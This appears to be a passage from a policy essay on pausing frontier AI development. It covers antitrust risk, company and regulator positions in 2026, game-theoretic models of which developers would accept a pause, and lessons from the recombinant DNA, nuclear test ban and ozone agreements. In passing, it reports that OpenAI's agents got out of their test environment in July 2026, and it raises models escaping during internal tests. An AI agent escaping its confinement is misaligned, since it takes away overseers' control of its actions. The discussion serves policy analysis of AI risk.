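The rule of reason might not protect the agreement either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. The Court's reasoning didn't depend on the size of the danger, so it might not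 help them to reply that losing control of an AI system is far more dangerous than a badly built bridge.

Nobody has tested an AI pause in court. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of a case, even one they would win, may deter companies from working together on safety.

### Safer ways to coordinate

A company takes the least legal risk if it pauses alone, as Anthropic did in November, but it should still be careful how it talks about the decision. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies formed an illegal agreement largely in public. Amodei published his essay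 on pacing on 12 September, and leaders of the other three companies endorsed it the same day. The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

They would have to prove that the companies agreed to something, not merely that they held similar opinions. They may also struggle to show that they lost anything. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed the case because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. But a signed pact to delay particular training runs would make both the agreement and the loss easier to prove. Even a public promise to pause "if our rivals do" is riskier than an unconditional one, because it looks more like an offer that rivals can accept.

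Shared safety standards carry a moderate antitrust risk that depends on what they require. A common test for whether a model helps people build weapons leaves each company free to decide how fast to work, while a common limit on training compute restricts development directly. Standards can also exclude smaller competitors. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that reduce competition.

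Sharing the information needed to check a pause could also expose companies to competition claims. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room prices through shared software. According to Legal 500, the court relied on the allegation that the hotels knowingly gave the software current, non-public data on prices and occupancy. AI companies that showed one another their training schedules might face a similar claim. An embedded evaluator could reduce this risk by seeing each company's schedule but telling the others only whether that company had complied. But the casinos also used an intermediary, so the evaluator would have to withhold anything that would help a company plan around its rivals.

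A government-ordered pause avoids most of these problems, because each company is then obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its competitors. Companies may also ask for such a law together. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the subscribers accept this and don't object to a request for an exemption. Informal encouragement from officials gives much weaker protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge of oil companies' scheme to raise prices gave the companies no immunity without authority from Congress.

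Congress could also exempt a defined kind of agreement from competition law. This would give companies the most certainty, but they would negotiate the limits themselves unless the exemption required official approval. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already reduces the risk for companies that register joint research. Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial, and the Act suits joint research better than agreements to do less research.

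Without new legislation, the Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue an advisory opinion. Courts may find this guidance persuasive, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that aggressive ones could still sue.

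### Where officials and companies stood in late 2026

The companies disagreed about whether they needed an exemption. Amodei wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no reason to wait for one. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. Both positions may be right, because talking about safety is probably legal already, but Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress, which may require a waiver.

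The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open. He was considering updating 2014 guidance that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, but said that no AI company had yet asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

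Updating the 2014 guidance would help with only part of the problem. That guidance covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Mondaq doubts that the same reasoning extends to how fast companies develop models or when they release them. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew more general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

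Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed an antitrust exemption, objecting to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's former antitrust chief, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts, and almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with the safety concerns under existing law, while another preferred that the government regulate AI development directly.

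## Working out which developers would accept a narrower pause

Even a lawful pause that inspectors can check needs companies and governments to accept it, and designers usually hope that a narrower pause will attract more of them. Dario Amodei's plan for talks with China rests on a similar idea. It has four levels in rising order of difficulty, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A higher level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The highest is a full pause.

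Amodei calls an agreement on a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He expects even the speed limit to be "very difficult" because AI has military value. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026) quotes this second remark to ridicule him.

His order of difficulty is plausible, but the levels differ in what developers would give up as well as in scope. A weapons ban forbids something that no legitimate company sells, so developers lose almost nothing by it. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have jointly asked for laws against AI-made bioweapons. Under a speed limit, developers would lose months of progress, and compliance would be much harder to verify. Support for the ban is therefore poor evidence that the same companies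 would accept even a small pause in development.

Amodei's change of mind is slightly better evidence. In January 2026 he thought slowing AI was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By November he supported waiting periods and capability thresholds but still rejected a pause. So at least one developer's answer depends on scope, although Amodei says faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face also changed his mind.

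Dario Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, adding parties to a pause could win his support, and so could narrowing its scope.

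### What a developer gains and loses

An example with invented numbers shows how narrowing a pause could change whether a developer accepts it. Suppose the developer values a good outcome at 100 and a catastrophe at zero, and believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody pauses.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of the pause | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 0 | 90 |
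| Narrow pause | 7% | 2 | 91 |
| Wide pause | 4% | 10 | 86 |
| Narrow pause with leakage | 8.5% | 2 | 89.5 |

The wide pause removes twice as much danger as the narrow one but requires the developer to give up five times as much, so the developer accepts only the narrow pause. If progress elsewhere cancels half of the safety benefit, the developer rejects the narrow pause too. It rejects the narrow pause whenever the chance of catastrophe stays above 8%.

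The answer also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks AI is. In the next table, the narrow pause always removes 30% of the danger and the wide pause 60%, and the costs stay the same.

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | No pause | Narrow pause | Wide pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 94.5 | 88 |
| 10% | 90 | 91 | 86 |
| 20% | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| 40% | 60 | 70 | 74 |

Narrowing the pause wins over only developers who put the danger between about 7% and 17%. A developer who puts it at 5% would refuse both pauses, and one who puts it at 20% would accept either rather than have none. In the surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5% to 10%, a range that includes the 7% threshold. Better evidence of danger could therefore win as much support as narrowing the pause.

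A wide pause may still be a good idea even if a developer refuses it. If a good outcome is worth 500 to the public and the costs are the same, the public values no pause at 450, the narrow pause at 463 and the wide pause at 470. But the costs of a wide pause may fall on the public too. Scher and colleagues, who advocate a wide halt, accept that it would give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

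The example may also overstate how much time narrow pauses gain. Lifland reports modelling in which every improved model from January 2027 is subject to a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. This delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Its six-week delay to pre-training would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. All of these are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

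### The temptation to continue

A company may want everyone to pause and still prefer to be the exception. Suppose there are two equal developers, and either one can cause a catastrophe. If both accept the narrow pause, the chance falls to 7% as before, but if only one does, it falls only to 9.5%. Each company then faces these values:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 91 | 88.5 |
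| Company continues | 90.5 | 90 |

Each company does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or continuing. Assurance is enough to sustain a pause here, because neither company has a reason to resume once each can see that the other has stopped.

Now suppose that continuing alone also brings a commercial lead worth 3. The company that continues gets 93.5 instead of 90.5, so the news that its rival has stopped becomes a reason to carry on. Inspectors can remove this temptation only if they are likely to catch a cheat in time for the rival to resume, which would leave both companies at 90. If the chance of catching the cheat is *q*, cheating is worth

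90*q* + 93.5(1 − *q*),

which is less than 91 only if *q* is above about 71%. A fine of more than 2.5 would also work, if the company were sure to pay it. A wider pause would probably make the lead more valuable, and would then need better inspectors or a larger fine.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two countries that might build superintelligence. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model has four possible situations:

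- **Safe Harmony:** both countries fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would prefer a joint pause, but each needs assurance about the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A joint pause becomes easier to sustain if the winner gains less advantage over the loser, or if the countries are less sure that superintelligence is possible. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. It also treats a pause as all or nothing, so it can't show whether a narrower one would win more support.

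*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. If a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, each suffers the same harm whether it wins or loses, so even the prospect of enormous harm doesn't deter them from racing. The two papers differ mainly over whether one competitor's restraint makes everyone safer. A developer that expects its rival to create the same danger anyway has no safety reason to stop. The paper proposes a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to share its exceptional profits, which would make losing the race less costly.

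AI Impacts, a research group, challenges the idea that developers can't escape the race. It asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei couldn't simply agree to pause and work out how to enforce it. Competition law and China are part of the answer. But because so few people are involved, they could assure each other that they are complying more easily than in most races.

### How a lead buys caution

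*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which is how bad a team considers a rival's victory, from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers that victory as bad as a disaster (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021).

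With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the follower can win only by taking less care. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the follower must choose a level below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower gives up the race if the second amount is at least as large, so the leader can safely choose

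*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's AI has only a 25% chance of being safe. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 50%. If a pause gives up time to gain safety, a company with a short lead can take only a small one unless its rivals join.

*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that extra teams and information about rivals' capabilities can each increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The findings probably differ because the competitors have different aims. A team choosing how much care to take may cut corners when it learns that a rival is close, whereas a company trying to keep to an agreed pace needs to know if its rival has broken the agreement. This gives inspectors another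 reason, besides competition law, to report only whether a company has complied.

### Many members or deep commitments

The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in environmental treaties. No world government can force a country to join a treaty, so membership has to be worth more to the country than staying out. A more demanding treaty burdens its members more, and outsiders benefit more without joining. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett therefore describes a choice between a less demanding treaty with many members and a more demanding one with few.

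Suppose ten equal developers would all accept a one-month pause, but only three would accept a six-month pause. The short pause would remove 10 company-months of AI development and the long one would remove 18. If AI danger were like pollution, where every tonne does similar harm wherever it comes from, the long pause would be better even though fewer developers would join it.

But one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. On this view, the short pause with ten members is better, because the seven developers who would carry on under the other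 pause matter more than the three who would stop.

The number of members matters less than who they are. Most of those 72 programmes had no prospect of affording a frontier training run. If the three developers who accept the long pause are the only ones that could build a dangerous model within six months, the pause covers every developer it needs to. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a risk of this size requires rules that reach beyond any single coalition, and proposes a United Nations process on verification. That process might bring in more countries, but it could take longer than the time available.

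### The leader and the close follower

The leader has most of the market to protect, so it should prefer a pause that lets it keep serving customers. It should also care a great deal about how the rule defines the stopping point. Suppose it is four months ahead of its closest rival. If both stop for three months, the leader keeps its lead. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond the leader's present level, the leader must stop at once while its rival catches up over the next four months.

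The close follower has the opposite preference, because a fixed limit on capability lets it catch up, while a simultaneous stop keeps it in second place. It may also gain the most from cheating, since a small secret advance would put it in front. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares this kind of pressure to Boeing's. People died after Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

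A waiting period probably hurts the leader more than its follower, because the leader gives up the temporary use of a better research assistant. But restraint can also benefit the leader by attracting recruits. Amodei says Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In his September essay, he went further and claimed that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice any commercial advantage. That may be true if a pause covers every close competitor for the same length of time, but it is doubtful if the pause lets followers catch up.

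### Companies further behind

A company far behind the frontier can easily support a pause that applies only at the frontier, because the pause wouldn't restrict it yet. Its support may disappear as it approaches the threshold. A compute floor, which reserves a minimum share of a company's chips for customers, could hurt it immediately. If the floor is 70%, a popular company already meets much of the requirement, while one with many chips and few customers has to find more customers, rent its chips out or leave them idle.

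Companies that are behind may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race took more risks when they were behind. A laboratory game is limited evidence about how a company with directors, lawyers and customers would behave, but the result fits the models in which a laggard races to overtake a cautious leader.

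An open-weight developer's willingness to accept a pause depends largely on whether the pause covers publication. A cap on the largest training runs may not affect the developer if its own models are smaller. A ban on publishing powerful models could end its business, though the same ban would not affect a company that never publishes weights. Restrictions on distillation would also hurt an open-weight developer that learns from the leaders' models, and a delay in the leaders' releases would give it less to learn from.

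Most start-ups would fall below a frontier threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier rules to concern only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because no start-up could pay for the largest training runs alone. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would lose little from a training pause, but might wait longer for better models if the pause also covered releases. Under a compute floor, it might get cheaper access, since developers would have more chips free to serve customers. Start-ups trying to reach the frontier themselves have the most to lose. Belfield warned that his argument would weaken if better algorithms or distributed training made frontier models cheaper.

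### Chip suppliers

A chip supplier such as Nvidia would lose little if its customers moved their chips from training models to running them for the public. A cap on total research compute would reduce demand more, and a halt to all large-scale computing could be ruinous. The effect of the proposed switch to inference-only chips is harder to judge, because it would make existing designs unsaleable for many uses, but the supplier might be able to sell the new chips.

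Suppliers might also have to enforce the pause. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, and he would let developers accumulate large numbers of chips only if they complied with frontier rules. This would give developers a strong reason to join, but suppliers would have to turn away some of their best customers.

### Leakage to Chinese developers

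If American companies pause alone, Chinese companies can continue. The AI Futures Project, ChinaTalk and Amodei all estimate the usual American lead at between four months and a year. thezvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and mainly doubts that China would go on to advance the frontier very far. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger American dominance.

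The lag limits how much an American pause can achieve. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep working at their usual speed, an American pause can delay the world's first dangerous model by at most seven months, because a Chinese company would then build it. A two-month pause could therefore have its full effect, but a two-year pause would still gain only seven months. The limit would rise to about a year if, as ChinaTalk expects, Chinese developers fell 13 or 14 months behind without American models to learn from.

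Short, narrow pauses therefore need China's agreement much less than long ones do. But Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, because he doesn't expect developers to learn how to align superintelligence within a year or two. If he is right, a pause short enough to work without China won't reduce the risk to that level.

An American pause would still cover a large share of the world's AI hardware. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. Amodei wants to preserve this advantage with export limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer lead would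 give American companies more time to pause safely.

The same measures could make China less willing to join. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The New Indian Express places the plan in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion situation, where the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't. It argues that the laggard will stop only when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. That seems too strong, since the gap in capability also affects the laggard's choice in the model, and a shortage of chips would widen that gap. Belfield's approach would at least give China something to gain from joining, because countries that accepted international inspection of their frontier AI could import advanced chips that outsiders couldn't buy.

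### Is a pause a way to protect the leaders?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics of Amodei's plan, including David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, and Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, make different parts of the case. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The company asking for limits is ahead.
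2. Limits of this kind help companies that are ahead.
3. Those companies would have a large say in the rules.
4. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down could do so without a rule.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals benefit the company. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but matters less to him than his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic is not delaying its public share offering. Anthropic's lead is a good reason to examine its proposals closely. But a leading developer that had found a real danger would also ask for limits, so the lead is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

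Whether limits help the leading companies depends on the rule. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and influence standards more easily than new competitors. The New Indian Express adds that requiring a certificate for each new level of capability would preserve the current ranking of companies. The usual reply is that the rules would bind only frontier companies. According to BestHub, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require testing only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

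That reply works for a small company that adapts existing models, but not for one trying to join the leaders, which would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. It also doesn't help large companies that are behind. In August, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump to oppose a proposed self-regulating body that they said would entrench the top three laboratories. The New Indian Express reports that their calls stopped the proposal.

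The calls also show that companies can influence the rules, though not always the companies that critics have in mind. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, so its influence has limits. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He expects that evaluators without the government enforcement that backs bank supervisors will either become too close to the company or be outmatched. A law with an independent regulator would address much of this objection while keeping the pause.

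According to The New Indian Express, Sacks argues that the two leading companies need no permission to slow down and that liability already makes developers pay for misaligned AI. He is right that companies can act alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. But in the two-company example, pausing alone reduces a company's value from 90 to 88.5 even if its rival gains no commercial lead, so a company can sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to go first. Liability is also limited, because courts award damages after the harm and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability but add regulation.

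A narrower rule binds fewer companies but is easier to tailor to one company's business. A useful check is whether the rule burdens its proposer more or less than its rivals. Anthropic would pass this check more easily by proposing a waiting period, which would temporarily take away its best AI research assistant, than by proposing mandatory tests that it already runs.

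## What earlier partial moratoria show about scope and support

Game theory can suggest when a narrower pause should win more support, but the numbers used are mostly invented, so real agreements are a useful, if rougher, check. Three nuclear powers gave up all but underground nuclear tests in 1963, molecular biologists put off certain experiments in 1974, and governments began to limit some ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987. Each agreement was widely accepted, though it left out much of what worried people. These cases help explain why a narrow scope worked and what happened to the activities left out, but three successes can't show how often it works.

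### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they could insert it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. But *E. coli* often lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so nobody knew where the new DNA might end up. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked that other scientists were asking for plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes) to do the same kind of experiment.

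In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

1. Making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins.
2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

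All other work could continue, including some that worried the committee. Its eleven members thought that ordinary animal DNA might contain sequences from tumour viruses, but they asked only that colleagues weigh experiments with it carefully. At least four of the eleven had already been putting frog or fruit-fly DNA into bacteria, so they had a personal interest in which experiments the moratorium covered. That doesn't prove they chose its scope to suit themselves, and two of the four had also built plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance, which was close to the work they proposed to stop.

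Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The narrow scope must have helped, since most biologists gave up nothing. But nobody proposed a wider moratorium, so we can't tell whether scientists would have refused one. They also had other reasons to comply: the scientists who asked for the moratorium had given up experiments of their own, they spoke for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and it was short.

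The letter was vague about when the moratorium should end. Scientists were to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new DNA from spreading. In practice, the moratorium ended at a conference that the committee had called for in the same letter. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared, and agreed that most of the work should go ahead under graded precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of precaution.

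| Level of risk | Some of the precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, and no eating or smoking | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, and bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory | DNA from mammals and birds |
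| High | Air locks, showers and treated exhaust air | Some work with organisms that cause disease |

The scientists still deferred a few experiments that they thought no laboratory could contain, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Most of the virus experiments could resume at the moderate level. Work with mammal DNA, which the letter had left to each scientist's judgement, now required a special laboratory and weakened bacteria. The rules had become milder but much broader. According to *Asilomar Conference*, they were the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency.

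The weakened bacteria made it much easier to end the moratorium. Participants expected that they could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and some were already developing them. AI developers have no safeguard as reassuring. They can confine a model to a test environment, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026.

AI companies also have far more money at stake than biologists did in 1975, when recombinant DNA had no practical application. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies also benefit more from secrecy, because they can sell a better model without revealing how they made it, while a biologist gains little from an experiment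 she can't publish. However, few companies can afford a frontier training run, and one should be easier to notice than a laboratory experiment.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

The nuclear powers couldn't rely on professional trust. Public alarm about their tests grew after 1954, when an American bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Negotiations for a complete ban began the next year and took eight years to produce a partial one, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

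An earlier, wider pause began in November 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped all nuclear testing, including underground tests. They relied on public statements, without inspections. So a wide scope was acceptable as long as everyone remained free to leave. After a year, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound. France, which had promised nothing, began testing in 1960, and the Soviet government warned that it might have to test too if the French continued. It resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* lists 177 explosions by the three powers in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958. Critics of AI pauses expect a similar burst of activity when a pause ends, though the Cold War had also become more dangerous between 1958 and 1962.

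A binding treaty was harder to agree because each side wanted to know whether the other was cheating. Other countries could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from a distance, but the tremors from an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, and accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspected test. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. It would allow at most three a year on its territory, while the United States eventually said it would accept no fewer than seven.

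In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the agreement, which removed the need for inspections, and finished the treaty in ten days. Narrowing the scope may have been necessary, but it wasn't enough. The Soviet Union had refused the same kind of treaty when the United States and Britain offered it in 1962. The Cuban Missile Crisis that October, which brought the two sides close to nuclear war, probably did more to change the Soviet position.

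The narrow treaty also affected the two main parties unequally. By the end of 1962, the United States had carried out 89 underground explosions and the Soviet Union only two. The Americans therefore had much more experience with the only kind of testing that would remain legal, which may be another reason for the Soviet refusal.

The counts before and after the treaty show what happened to the exempted activity. They include the two bombs dropped on Japan.

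| Nuclear explosions | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, in the air or under water | 457 | 0 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| France and China, in the air | 4 | 69 |
| France and China, underground | 5 | 177 |

The three original parties never again tested in the air or under water, but they tested more often than before. They averaged about 31 explosions a year up to 1963 and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped. The Nuclear Museum quotes a passage in which the State Department conceded that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". It also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

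The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which was what had frightened the public, though the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground explosions also leaked radioactive material. The treaty forbids such leaks if the material crosses the testing country's border. It mostly failed to slow the arms race, because weapons designers could learn much of what they wanted to know from underground tests. An AI pause that leaves post-training and internal use alone could fail in the same way if companies can get most of their progress from those two activities.

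More than a hundred countries eventually signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but France and China did not. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A pause that only the leading AI developers accepted would likewise leave others free to continue, and a dangerous model can do more harm outside its own country than a test explosion can.

The treaty has no end date, and its preamble promises further talks on a ban covering every kind of test. In 1988 six countries proposed amending it to ban all tests. Any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties, and at a conference in January 1991 the United States made clear that it would block one. A separate treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial one, and had still not entered into force when the Arms Control Association last reviewed its status in October 2025. If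 a narrow AI pause is accepted as a first step, the second may also take a long time. The narrow agreement may even delay it by removing the harm that people can see.

The treaty's negotiators refused to exempt explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a harbour, because nobody could reliably tell them from weapons tests without additional controls. Most proposals for an AI pause, by contrast, would exempt safety research, which would leave inspectors to judge what the work is for.

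The main difference between AI and nuclear testing is how easily the activities that matter can be detected. The negotiators prohibited only the tests that other countries could detect. Applied to AI, the same rule would delay public releases but permit secret training, so it would do little about a model that escapes during an internal test. Developers would also have a commercial reason to oppose the rule, because delaying releases would lose them sales. Governments had no such reason to oppose a test ban, since they didn't sell their nuclear tests.

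### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

The partial nuclear test ban still allowed underground tests, which were nearly as useful to weapons designers as tests in the air. This made the ban easy to accept but limited what it achieved. Under the ozone agreement, companies switched to chemicals that were less harmful than the ones it restricted, so the switch mattered much less.

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The original treaty, printed in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Each country had to hold its use of CFCs at the 1986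 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Countries only had to freeze their use of halons, starting in 1992. Developing countries that used little of either could delay these steps by ten years.

The limits applied to a weighted total:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

Under the Montreal Protocol, a tonne of CFC-12 counts as 1.0 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, so a country using 100 tonnes of the first and 50 of the second has a calculated level of 130. It could meet its limit by cutting whichever chemical it could most easily do without. Nobody has a comparable scale for AI that measures the danger of pre-training, post-training and internal use in the same units.

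Governments also put countries that stayed outside the treaty at a disadvantage. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year, and later certain products that contained them. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. In Scott Barrett's terms, the treaty was modest, and countries were better off inside it than outside.

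### Why DuPont changed its mind

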